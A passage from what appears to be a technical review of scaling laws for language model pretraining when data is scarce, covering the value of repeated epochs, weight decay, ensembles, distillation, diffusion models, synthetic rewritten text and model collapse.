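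These recommendations contradict those of Muennighoff's group, which advised developers short of text to put slightly more of any additional compute into epochs than into parameters. Lovelace's group attributes that advice to the constants for fresh text, which the earlier study took from experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues. Those constants explain only 71% of the variation among Muennighoff's single-epoch runs, compared with 99% for constants fitted to the runs themselves. With the better constants, the discount on excess parameters almost vanishes and the advice reverses. But one measurement still supports the older advice. With 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, Muennighoff's group trained a 6.3-billion-parameter model for 9.7 epochs and an 8.7-billion-parameter model for 7.1, and the smaller model had the lower loss, 2.359 against 2.376. That budget is more than 300 times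 the largest that Lovelace's group tested, and the refitted formula does not change the result.

P varies with the training data and settings. Switching from general web text to a filtered educational selection changed it by just 5%. Strong weight decay, which pulls all parameters toward zero during training and so discourages memorization, cut it by about 70% but also raised the loss on fresh text.

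### Reading the value from measured curves

Both approaches infer the value of a repeat from a formula, so an error in the formula becomes an error in the value. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoid most of this by training every model size on different amounts of fresh text as well. To value a repeated run, they look up how much fresh text gives the same model the same loss. If that amount is U_eq, a repeated token is worth

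η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U)

where D, as before, counts repeats. A value of 1 means that repeats were as good as fresh text, and 0 that they were useless. Nothing prevents η from being negative.

Their main grid covers five model sizes from 23 million to 361 million parameters, 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter, and 1 to 16 epochs. In the second epoch, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens at every budget. After that, its value depended heavily on the number of training tokens per parameter. By eight epochs, the average value of the repeats was zero or below at 5 tokens per parameter, but still about 0.65 at 300.

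Chai and Xiong summarize the decline with a half-value epoch count, the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average:

R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

R_c, the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth on average half as much as fresh ones, is about 4 at 5 tokens per parameter, 5 or 6 at 20, and 11 at 300. It hardly depends on the size of the model. In Muennighoff's formula, the average falls to half only after about 25 epochs, whatever the model and corpus. Because R_c is based on an average over all the repeats, tokens in the last epoch before it are worth much less than half as much as fresh ones.

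D depends on the number of epochs, so someone who knows only the size of the collection has to solve for R_c, which is about 3.7 × (U/N)^0.32. A developer with 20 unique tokens per parameter, enough for a compute-optimal run without repetition, could train for nine or ten epochs before the repeats were worth only half as much as fresh text.

The effective-data approach also cannot describe runs in which repetition raises the loss. Chai and Xiong's experiments include 80 repeated runs that can be compared with a single epoch of the same model on the same text, and 21 of them ended with a higher loss than the single epoch. When Chai and Xiong fitted an effective-data law to all their runs, its typical error was 13% of the loss, compared with 3% for a law with an additive penalty, like Lovelace's.

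They also measured the cost of repetition directly, as the extra loss compared with an equally long run on fresh text. It follows a power law in a single quantity,

z = (R − 1) × N/U

which is the same combination as in Lovelace's penalty. N here includes the embeddings, the parameters that store a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The extra loss is about 0.02 × z^1.07 bits per byte. (Bits per byte measures loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. For these models it is around 1.)

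From this they calculate how much compute is useful for training on a fixed amount of text. With half a billion unique tokens, the lowest loss in their range comes at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, or 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Using more compute raises the loss, however the developer divides it between parameters and epochs. With a billion tokens, the useful compute is almost four times as large. They trained their models without weight decay, which would change these limits. They also did not test very large models with fewer than 5 training tokens per parameter, where Lovelace's law still predicts gains.

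### Pricing the second, fourth and eighth epoch

In a separate series of runs, Chai and Xiong trained models of several sizes on the same billion tokens of web text. One has 252 million parameters, so each epoch takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Its loss is 1.084 bits per byte after one epoch, 1.035 after two, 1.007 after four and 0.999 after eight. On 4 billion fresh tokens the same model reaches 0.996.

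The table converts these losses into the number of fresh tokens, in billions, that would have produced the same loss. The conversion uses a power-law curve through the two fresh-text results, with the exponent that Chai and Xiong fitted. Their calculation stops at four epochs, and the table extends it to eight and sixteen.

| Epochs over 1 billion tokens | Muennighoff's formula | Measured, 252 million parameters | Measured, 1 billion parameters |
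|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 1.93 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 3.1 | less than 1 |

For the smaller model, the second epoch is worth 93% of an epoch of fresh data. Processing a token takes 1.5 billion operations, so gaining the equivalent of one fresh token from the second epoch takes about 1.6 billion. The fourth epoch is worth about half as much as fresh data, estimated by interpolation, so the same gain takes about 3 billion operations. The eighth is worth 2% at most, so the same gain takes at least 50 times as many operations as it would with fresh data, and the epoch's benefit is too small to distinguish from the normal variation between runs. A ninth epoch would make the model worse, since the model's loss is lowest at 7.9 epochs.

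The same figures give the rate at which compute can replace data for a model of fixed size. Two epochs over a billion tokens match one epoch over 1.93 billion, so the developer can do without almost half the text by using 4% more compute. Four epochs match one epoch over 3.1 billion tokens with 27% more compute, and eight match one over 3.7 billion with 2.1 times the compute. More repetition never makes the text worth more than about 3.7 times its length to this model, whereas the limit in Muennighoff's formula is 16 times.

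How many times text can usefully be repeated depends on the model. The billion-parameter model does best with four epochs, when the text is worth 2.8 times its length in fresh text, and after sixteen epochs it is worse than after one. A model with 59 million parameters had still not got worse after 64 epochs, and by the same calculation the text was worth about seven times its length. The larger model still has the lower loss when each trains for its best number of epochs, because it gets more out of each fresh token.

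Chai and Xiong put the second-epoch value for the 252-million-parameter model between 0.75 and 1.03, depending on the exponent of the curve. Even 4 billion tokens is only about 16 per parameter for this model, slightly below the compute-optimal ratio. The rates therefore apply to a model that is somewhat large for its text, and they do not describe how to reach each loss with the least compute.

### Does more text per parameter help or hurt?

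Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, arrive at the opposite trend. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, and kept the shape of Muennighoff's formula but let R* vary:

R* = K × (U/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41

In this law, a repeated token is worth less when the model is larger or when there is more unique text per parameter. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, R* is about 19 for the smallest model tested and 4 for the largest. Extrapolating to 3 billion parameters gives about 2. Four epochs is therefore the right number only for models of about that size trained on near the compute-optimal amount of data. For larger models or larger collections of text, the right number is lower.

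Chai and Xiong suggest two reasons why their results differ from those of Qin's group. First, Qin's group adjusted weight decay for its models, up to 16 times the usual strength, while Chai and Xiong used none. Second, the groups derive the value of a repeat differently. Where there is plenty of text, the loss curve is nearly flat, so a small error in the fitted loss becomes a large error in the number of fresh tokens. When Chai and Xiong used a fitted law to calculate values on their own grid, the upward trend disappeared, but no downward trend appeared. Qin's group also counts only fresh tokens per parameter, but this does not explain the difference, because at a given number of epochs that count is proportional to the one that includes repeats.

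Qin's published constants suggest that this is a serious problem. Under Qin's law, doubling a 600-million-parameter model's fresh training text from 30 billion to 60 billion tokens would reduce its loss by about 5%. The law's typical error on repeated runs is 3.5%, which could change the estimated value of a second epoch by more than half.

Other work also points toward Chai and Xiong's answer. Lovelace's penalty shrinks as unique text grows, and *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title through a mathematical analysis of linear regression, a far simpler kind of learning. For models with little or no weight decay, the measured curves deserve more trust, but the question is open for carefully regularized models. Only Qin and colleagues, among these groups, have adjusted weight decay in this way, and nobody has used measured curves to find the value of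 repeats for such models.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in what experimenters hold fixed. Whether larger models tolerate repetition better or worse depends on how z changes with model size, and Chai and Xiong tested three designs.

| Held fixed as the model grows | What happens to z | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens (1 billion) | Rises with model size | Best number of epochs falls from 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion |
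| Unique tokens per parameter (2.5) | Falls slightly | Best number stays near 4 on web text, from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters |
| Training tokens per parameter (20), half of them from a sample seen 8 times | Falls slightly | Extra loss on web text falls by a third, from 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters |

In the second and third designs, z falls because embeddings make up a smaller share of a larger model. The three results are compatible, but someone who read only one could conclude that larger models overfit more, less or about the same, depending on which one they read.

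Whether repetition looks worthwhile depends just as much on the baseline. After four epochs on a billion tokens, the billion-parameter model has a loss of 0.979 bits per byte, down from 1.070 after one epoch, so a developer who has no other text should clearly keep repeating it. With 4 billion fresh tokens the model would have reached 0.955, so a developer who could obtain more text should do that instead.

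Muennighoff's and Hernandez's results are also consistent once z is taken into account. Four epochs with 20 training tokens per parameter give a z of about 0.6 and an extra loss of roughly 0.01 bits per byte, which is hard to notice. In Hernandez's experiment, the 800-million-parameter model saw 100 million tokens 100 times, which gives a z of almost 800 when calculated for those tokens alone.

With 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues found the lowest loss at 59 epochs, whether or not they had first removed duplicate passages from the text. The best models there had at least 140 million parameters, so z was above 80. On Chai and Xiong's grid, a z that high would add more than 2 bits per byte and ruin the model. The two groups' training recipes must therefore differ greatly in how much they make models overfit. In Lovelace and colleagues' refit, the penalty constant for Muennighoff's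 runs is about an eighth of the constant for Lovelace and colleagues' own runs. No one has shown which differences in training are responsible. Until someone does, a half-value epoch count measured with one recipe is a poor guide to another.

### Order, concentration and type of text

Two runs with the same model size, the same unique tokens and the same number of epochs can still end with different losses, depending on the order of the data. Repeats should be far apart, because when Chai and Xiong showed a model each portion of the text several times in a row before moving on, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with ordinary epochs. Reordering the portions within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01.

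It also helps to spread repeats over many passages. In 18 paired comparisons, one model drew half of its training tokens from a sample it saw twice, and the other drew a third from a smaller sample it saw four times. Both had the same total numbers of training tokens, unique tokens and repeats. The second model did worse in every pair, though only by 0.004 bits per byte on average. Repeating part of the text also does less harm than the formula for repeating whole collections predicts. When applied to the repeated sample and scaled to its share of the training tokens, that formula overestimates the harm about fourfold.

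Code can be repeated fewer times than prose before the model gets worse. Chai and Xiong trained a small model separately on seven kinds of text, with 200 million unique tokens of each. On all seven, the model improved for at least four epochs. By sixteen epochs, the loss on code had risen 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen. The loss rose more on kinds of text with a more predictable mix of tokens. With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, models trained on code did best after about three epochs and were worse after twelve than after one, whereas models trained on web text were still slightly better after twelve than after one. The exchange rate between compute and data therefore depends on the kind of data, and it is least favourable for code, which is the most repetitive.

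A developer can also vary the repeats by randomizing how text is split into tokens, so that the model sees the same sentence in different pieces each time. In Chai and Xiong's tests, this raised the loss slightly at up to four epochs, because the model had to learn several ways of splitting the same text. At sixteen epochs, it lowered the loss by 0.15 bits per byte, removing about three quarters of the increase between the fourth epoch and the sixteenth.

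## How far unlimited compute can make up for fixed data

In many of the experiments on repeated text, extra compute eventually made the model worse, though that may reflect the training settings more than the text. To find out how much a model can learn from a text when compute is plentiful, researchers hold the number of unique tokens fixed, keep adding compute in whatever way lowers the loss, and estimate the loss that the results approach. This limit gives the data minimum, the least data that the training method needs to reach that loss. If a method approaches a loss of 3.43 on 200 million tokens, it needs at least 200 million tokens to reach 3.43, however much compute it uses.

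### Extrapolating to unlimited compute

Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimate the limit by training models of increasing size on the same text. They tune the training settings separately for each size and fit a curve to the losses:

L(N) = L∞ + A/N^a

As N grows, the last term shrinks toward zero, and L∞ is the loss that remains.

They then convert this loss into a data efficiency gain, which is how many times as much text an ordinary training method would need to match the better one. To calculate it, they measure how the ordinary method's loss falls as the amount of text grows. On 200 million tokens, that loss is 3.75, and the part of it above a floor of about 1.9 shrinks roughly as U^−0.235, where U is the number of tokens. To match the better method's estimated limit of 3.17, that part has to fall from 1.85 to 1.27, which takes about five times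 as much text. The conversion magnifies errors in the estimated limit. If the true limit were 3.20, the gain would be about a tenth smaller.

### Stronger weight decay

For the ordinary method, Kim and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 and chose the model size, learning rate and number of epochs that gave the lowest loss. The best model had 600 million parameters. Beyond a certain point, adding parameters or epochs raised the loss.

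At each training step, weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly. Training keeps restoring the parameters that encode a pattern found throughout the text, but an adjustment that encodes a peculiarity of one passage is not reinforced until the model sees that passage again. In these experiments, an epoch took about 800 steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.1 shrinks the parameters by 0.01% per step, so 92% of an adjustment that was not reinforced would be left after one epoch. With a weight decay of 3.2, only 8% would be left.

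The best weight decay was 3.2 for the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, and 0.8 for the smallest, with 150 million. The value of 3.2 is about 30 times the usual strength. With the settings tuned at each size, larger models always did better, and the fitted curve approaches a loss of 3.43, a data efficiency gain of 2.29. The 1.4-billion-parameter model had already achieved a gain of 2.09, so little of the estimated gain depends on extrapolation. The tuning was essential, because when the group used the smallest model's best weight decay at every size, the loss no longer fell steadily as the models grew.

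### Averaging many models

The limit of 3.43 applies to a single model, and Kim and colleagues got below it with ensembles. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text, each with different random starting parameters and the passages in a different order. The models learn the same general patterns but memorize different accidental details of the text, and averaging reduces the effect of those details. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.1. Their losses are 0.69 and 2.30, or 1.50 on average, but the averaged probability of 0.3 has a loss of 1.20.

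An ensemble of four 300-million-parameter models reached a loss of about 3.37, which is lower than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Separate training matters, since ten models trained jointly had a loss only 0.02 lower than that of one model. Members of an ensemble can also memorize more than a lone model should, because averaging their outputs undoes some of the damage. In nearly every case, the best ensembles trained for twice as many epochs as the best single model, with half the weight decay.

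The group estimated the limit for ensembles in two steps. For each of four model sizes, it fitted a curve to the loss as the number of members grew. It then fitted another curve to the four resulting limits as the models grew, which gives a loss of 3.17 and a gain of 5.17. Experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens gave similar gains. The best ensemble it trained on 200 million tokens, with five 1.4-billion-parameter models, had a gain of 3.75. The group describes the limits as rough estimates, and four points provide little check on a curve with three constants.

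An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one member. Distillation avoids most of this extra compute by training a single model, the student, to imitate the ensemble. Kim and colleagues trained their student on the original text mixed with text that the ensemble's members had generated. The generated text adds continuations that the ensemble gives a high probability but that don't appear in the original. Their ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models had a loss of 3.32, and a student the size of one member reached 3.36. The best ordinary model of that size had a loss of 3.57, so the student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

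Even a single model can be the teacher. A model with a loss of 3.71 generated text for a student with the same number of parameters, and the student reached a loss of 3.44 by training on a mixture of that text and the original human text. The mixture had to include the original text, because a student trained only on generated text ended at 4.07.

### What the gains cost

The table estimates the training compute from C ≈ 6ND and the group's settings. It assumes that the members of the largest ensemble trained for twice as many epochs as the best single model, as the members of the other ensembles did. The exchange rate in the last column is this compute divided by the compute the ordinary method would use to reach the same loss with enough text, if it kept a 600-million-parameter model and trained for four to eight epochs.

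| Method, on 200 million tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Data efficiency gain | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 1 | 1 |
| One 1.4-billion-parameter model, strong weight decay | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 | 1–2 |
| Eight 300-million-parameter models | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 3.1 | 5–10 |
| Five 1.4-billion-parameter models | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 3.75 | 6–12 |
| 300-million-parameter student of the eight models | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.7 | 10–20 |

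(The gains for the eight models and their student come from the conversion described above.)

Replacing half the text therefore takes up to about twice the compute, and replacing almost three quarters of it takes 6 to 12 times as much. The Chinchilla law gives 1.26 times the compute for half the text and 4.3 times for a quarter, but its baseline is a compute-optimal run on fresh text, while Kim and colleagues' baseline already repeats its text. The true rates are probably higher than those in the table, because the ordinary method is designed to reach the lowest loss rather than use the least compute, and a developer with plenty of text could reach the same losses with less compute. The table also leaves out the compute for the many runs the group needed to find good settings.

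*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work needed for that search by fitting rules to 110 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of epochs. In its rule for weight decay, the best value rises by about a third when the model doubles in size, rises by more than half when the number of epochs doubles, and falls by almost half when the amount of text doubles.

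They also show that further gains take much more compute. On 100 million tokens, their method reaches a loss of 3.27 with 10¹⁹ FLOP and just under 3.20 with 10²⁰. By Kim and colleagues' data curve, which comes from a different collection of text, that tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss as much as about a quarter more data would. Better settings helped just as much without extra compute. The recipe that Lovelace's group had used, with a fixed weight decay, reached 3.35 with 10¹⁹ FLOP. That was its best result with any amount of compute, and under its scaling law, more compute would raise the loss.

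### Diffusion models

Another way to discourage memorization is to change the prediction task on each pass through the data. Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning that they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model is trained on text in which a random share of the tokens, from almost none to almost all, are hidden, and it predicts them from the remaining tokens on both sides. Different tokens are hidden on each pass.

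*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* compares 100 diffusion models with 100 autoregressive models, trained on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. The autoregressive models did better at first, but the diffusion models overtook them as compute increased. On 100 million tokens, autoregressive models did best after 50 epochs and diffusion models after 500. In Muennighoff's effective-data formula, the constant R* was about 500 for diffusion models, compared with 15 for autoregressive ones. Taken literally, this means repetition could make a text as useful as 500 times as much fresh text. Ni and colleagues also reported in 2025 that diffusion models do better when text is scarce. But diffusion models get less out of fresh text, and in earlier single-pass comparisons they needed up to 16 times as much compute to match autoregressive models.

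Both groups used the usual weight decay of 0.1. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens with much stronger weight decay. They tuned it for the autoregressive models and used the same values for the diffusion models. The table shows the losses for three model sizes.

| Method | 140 million | 257 million | 664 million |
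|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, ordinary weight decay | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, ordinary weight decay | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Autoregressive, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |
| Autoregressive, strong weight decay and masked inputs | 3.47 | 3.40 | 3.33 |

With ordinary weight decay, diffusion models have losses 0.14 to 0.30 lower than autoregressive models. With strong weight decay, the autoregressive models have slightly lower losses at every size, after 16 or 32 epochs instead of hundreds. Most of diffusion's apparent advantage therefore came from comparing it with poorly regularized autoregressive models. The remaining difference doesn't show which is better, because the loss calculated for a diffusion model is only an upper bound on its true loss. The gap also shrinks as the models get larger, and Xu and colleagues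 did not tune the weight decay for the diffusion models.

### Masked inputs and other variations

Hiding random tokens can also help an autoregressive model. In Xu and colleagues' masked-input method, the model predicts the next token both in the intact text and in a copy with up to half of the tokens hidden. The second forward pass roughly doubles the compute needed for each training step. On 100 million tokens, the improvement grew from 0.006 for a 72-million-parameter model to 0.03 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

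They estimate that, with unlimited model size, using the method is equivalent to having 1.28 to 1.34 times as much text when there are 200 to 400 million unique tokens, but only 1.06 times as much when there are 100 million. Loss improved with every random seed they tried. The evidence from other tests is weaker. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose from 45% to 55%, but guessing would get 50%.

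Similar methods appear to help much more when weight decay is weak. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens with a weight decay of only 0.033. Without these methods, its lowest loss was 4.015, after 16 epochs. Hiding 15% of the input tokens lowered this to 3.910, and replacing 15% with random tokens lowered it to 3.841. The best combination lowered it to 3.805 by replacing a few tokens, reversing some passages and sometimes making the model predict a token further ahead than the next one.

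Hiding tokens improved Chen and colleagues' model by about 0.1, but improved Xu and colleagues' 140-million-parameter model by only 0.003 in the run shown in the table. The two groups hid tokens in different ways and used different text, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the large difference suggests that weight decay and hiding tokens prevent much of the same memorization, and that a developer who uses both will gain much less than the sum of their separate benefits.

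### Larger models lose more when data is scarce

Xu and colleagues also trained five model sizes on four amounts of text, from 100 to 400 million tokens, and found that cutting the data raised the loss more for larger models. A small model cannot make full use of the extra text, so removing it does less harm. The Chinchilla law cannot reproduce this pattern because it adds separate terms for model size and data, so a given cut in data raises the predicted loss by the same amount for every model.

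They propose a coupled scaling law, which they call SoftQ:

L(N, U) = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ determines how sharply the limiting factor changes from model size to data. With its fitted constants, the coupled law gives a rise in loss of 0.26 for a 72-million-parameter model and 0.44 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model when the text is cut from 400 to 100 million tokens. The additive law, fitted to the same 20 runs, gives 0.35 for both. Xu and colleagues tested the laws by fitting them to runs with up to 300 million tokens and predicting the losses at 400 million. The typical error was 0.006 for the coupled law and 0.031 for the additive law. The coupled law also fitted Kim and colleagues' runs about five times as closely.

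Like the power q in Videau and colleagues' formula, the outer power doesn't change the equal-loss curves, so reaching a given loss still requires a minimum amount of data. The exponents inside the brackets, 0.80 and 0.70, are about twice those of the refitted Chinchilla law, so the curves bend more sharply. By this law, a model with 72 million parameters trained on 400 million tokens can be matched with half the data by a model with 121 million parameters. Matching a 257-million-parameter model with half the data would take a model more than 30 times as large. A 664-million-parameter model trained on 400 million tokens couldn't be matched by a model of any size with less than about 270 million tokens. These calculations apply when the developer tunes the number of epochs and the weight decay at every model size.

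The choice of law also affects the estimated limits. For 100 million tokens and an infinitely large model, the additive law predicts a loss of 3.16 and the coupled law 3.30. The best real model in the series had a loss of about 3.34. At 200 million tokens, the estimated gain from masked inputs ranges from 1.06 to 1.47, depending on which of four laws describes the baseline. The coupled law predicts better, which is a reason to prefer its estimate of 1.34, but nobody has tested the law on models or datasets as large as those leading developers use.

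### A contest with no limit on compute

Q Labs runs a contest, NanoGPT Slowrun, in which participants train on the same 100 million tokens of web text and try to reach the lowest loss, using as much compute as they like. In *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), an ensemble of eight models with 1.8 billion parameters each, all trained for 32 epochs, reached a loss of 3.048. This made it about 10 times as data-efficient as the contest's baseline, the open-source training program nanochat.

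The paper's own method saves a copy of the model every two epochs and then raises the learning rate, which pushes the model toward a different solution. Each new copy learns from both the text and the previous copy's predictions. The method then combines the copies, giving more weight to those that improve the combined predictions on held-out text. It matched the ensemble's loss after about 56 total epochs instead of 256. Its gain was about 12 after 256 epochs and 12.9 after 960 epochs, when its loss was 2.987.

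Almost four times the compute therefore raised the gain by less than a tenth. The 960 epochs took about 10²¹ FLOP, not counting the compute for the previous copies' predictions. Training a model of the same size for one pass over 12.9 times as much text would take 1/74 as much compute. A smaller model would suit that amount of text better and need even less compute, so the true ratio is probably higher than 74. The method also uses some text beyond the 100 million tokens to choose the weights, which makes the result look slightly better than it is.

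### Why the two ceilings cannot be multiplied

Under the refitted Chinchilla law, using larger models can make a fixed dataset worth at most about seven times as much data. Under Muennighoff's formula, repeating the data can make it worth at most about sixteen times as much. The table compares these older limits with newer results. Each gain is measured against its own baseline, so a larger number does not necessarily mean a better method.

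| Source of the gain | Largest gain in real runs | Estimated limit | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, single pass (Chinchilla law) | – | 7 | Compute-optimal run on fresh text |
| Repetition (Muennighoff's formula) | – | 16 | The same model on fresh text |
| One model, strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 2.09 | 2.29 | Repeated text, ordinary weight decay |
| Ensembles (Kim and colleagues) | 3.75 | 5.17 | Repeated text, ordinary weight decay |
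| Masked inputs (Xu and colleagues) | – | About 1.3 | Repeated text, strong weight decay |
| Copies from long runs (Mandal and colleagues) | 12.9 | – | nanochat |

The first two ceilings can be multiplied only if a repeated token has the same value in a model of any size, as Muennighoff's formula assumes. The combined formulas do multiply them, which suggests that compute could replace more than 99% of the data. But Chai and Xiong found that larger models can be trained on the same text fewer times. The sevenfold ceiling needs an infinitely large model, and Lovelace's law implies that for such a model even a second epoch does more harm than good, so the sixteenfold gain disappears.

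Strong weight decay reduces this conflict but does not remove it. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on 200 million tokens, the best number of epochs still fell from 16 for the smallest model to 8 for the largest. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on 100 million tokens, it fell from 32 to 16. Ensembles partly avoid the problem, because adding members increases the total parameter count without making any one model larger. This may be why they have kept improving with compute where single models stopped.

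The gains in the lower rows cannot be multiplied together either. The ensembles' gain of 5.17 already includes the effect of strong weight decay, and no one has measured how much masked inputs would add to an ensemble.

### A minimum that depends on the method

The minimum amount of data needed to reach a given loss depends on the training method as well as the text, and a better method can lower it. Kim and colleagues' ordinary method reaches a certain loss with 1.6 billion tokens. Given the gains they estimate, a single model with strong weight decay could approach that loss with about 700 million tokens of the same text, and an ensemble could do so with about 310 million.

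Every method needs some minimum amount of data, because training cannot recover a fact that the text neither contains nor implies. Mandal and colleagues compare their approach with Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to simpler ones. The amount of data such a predictor needed would be a natural lower bound, but no computer can carry out the calculation, so nobody knows how far below the present minimums better methods could go.

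## Data made, selected or enriched with compute

The curves so far treat every token as equally useful, but a page from a chemistry textbook teaches a model more than a page of shopping links. Developers can use compute to improve their training data by rewriting pages, discarding the worst ones, or having a stronger model guide the new one's predictions. Each of these methods can reduce the amount of text a model needs, but also makes it harder to say how much compute the model took.

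### Rewritten web pages

Most synthetic training text starts as a web page. A developer has an existing language model, the generator, rewrite the page, for example as an encyclopaedia article or a list of questions and answers. A new model, the student, then trains on a mixture of original and rewritten pages.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, to measure how synthetic text affects training. A generator with 7 billion parameters rewrote unfiltered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Models trained only on the rewritten pages learned no faster than models trained on the originals. But at the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten and two thirds original text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models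 trained only on the originals. The generator also wrote textbook chapters from keywords. Models trained only on these chapters had a notably higher loss than models trained on web pages, and a mixture with one third textbook text overtook web text alone only after about 20 billion tokens.

With this speed-up, the student needs fewer tokens and therefore less training compute. This shifts the whole equal-loss curve toward the origin rather than exchanging compute for data. Some of the shift probably comes from cleaning the text. The baseline was raw web text, and one instruction asked for clear, well-structured English, which Kang and colleagues compare to aggressive filtering.

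Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared rewritten web pages with carefully filtered web text. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them synthetic, and averaged their scores on 12 tests. The best existing web collection scored 13.8. Rewriting pages as mathematics problems raised the score to 15.3, and as tables to 14.8, but rewriting them in a Wikipedia-like style lowered it to 13.1. Most of the rewriting instructions from earlier work did no better than the filtered web text.

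The best share of synthetic text was 60% to 80% in these experiments, but only about 30% in Kang's. This may be because Kang's group measured loss on natural text, while Niklaus's group scored answers to test questions, which resemble the rewritten pages more closely than natural text does. Models trained with synthetic text did worse than the web-text baseline on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday description.

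Both groups found that increasing the generator's size soon stops helping. In Kang's tests, a generator with 8 billion parameters was better than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better. In Niklaus's tests, 1 billion parameters were enough for most instructions. Varied output mattered more than following instructions exactly. When Niklaus and colleagues asked for mathematics problems, one generator followed the format every time, but 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with the same word. Another gave complete solutions only 68% of the time, yet models trained on its more varied text performed better.

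### How far a fixed text stretches

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the same group's work on unlimited compute, measured how much a model improves when rewritten versions of its 200 million tokens of web text are added to the training data. The student model had 300 million parameters, and its lowest loss without synthetic text was 3.55. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters wrote up to 32 versions of each document. With these added, the student's loss on ordinary web text fell to 3.41, a data efficiency gain of 1.48, and appeared to level off there.

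The gain rose further, to 1.64, when Kim's group placed the 32 versions of a document one after another, with the original at the end, instead of shuffling all the versions. In another variant, the generator inserted explanations into the original document, each deriving the next part from what came before, and the gain reached 1.80. Neither method's gain had clearly levelled off at 32 generations per document. Part of the advantage was that the students could train for five times as many steps before they overfitted.

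These gains add to those from ensembles. Kim's group estimates that averaging the predictions of an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models, trained on the original text alone, would give a loss of 3.31. Rewriting the text lowered that limit by at least 0.12. Text generated by an earlier model of the same size, trained on the same data, did not lower it.

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, report much larger gains. They gave students a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of text. Whenever a student stopped improving, they retrained the generator, rewarding it for text that was well written, faithful to the source and useful to the student at that stage. For a 400-million-parameter student with 0.8 billion tokens, repeating the text worked as well as a single pass over 6.6 billion fresh tokens. The new method worked as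 well as a single pass over 34.1 billion, or 5.2 times as many. For students with 1.1 and 2 billion parameters, it was equivalent to 3.7 and 3.4 times as many fresh tokens as repetition.

Yu and Xiong calculate these values from average accuracy on nine tests, so they are not comparable with the gains in loss. Both larger students beat models trained on the same number of fresh tokens, which suggests that the synthetic text suited the tests better than ordinary text did. The reward for usefulness also relied on a collection of practice tasks with answers. On HellaSwag, the method closed only 42% to 49% of the gap between repetition and fresh text at the three model sizes. The gain is therefore likely to be smaller than these values for a developer who wants to predict ordinary text.

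### Model collapse

Errors can build up when models train on text generated by earlier models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline in performance when successive generations train on more and more AI-generated data. According to the review, collapse is inevitable if they train only on AI-generated data.

For example, suppose a program estimates the average height of a population from 1,000 people. It then generates 1,000 heights that vary around its estimate, discards the previous 1,000, estimates again from the new ones, and repeats the process. Every round adds a new sampling error, so after ten rounds the variance of the estimate is ten times what it was after the first, and it keeps growing. If the program instead keeps the heights from every round, those added in round t make up only 1/t of the total, so their sampling error is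 divided by t. The variance is then the original one multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which stays below 1.65.

Keeping the real data also works in richer settings. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that the error levels off at a fairly low value when synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) adds that the error doesn't grow without limit even though the share of real data falls toward zero over many generations of accumulation.

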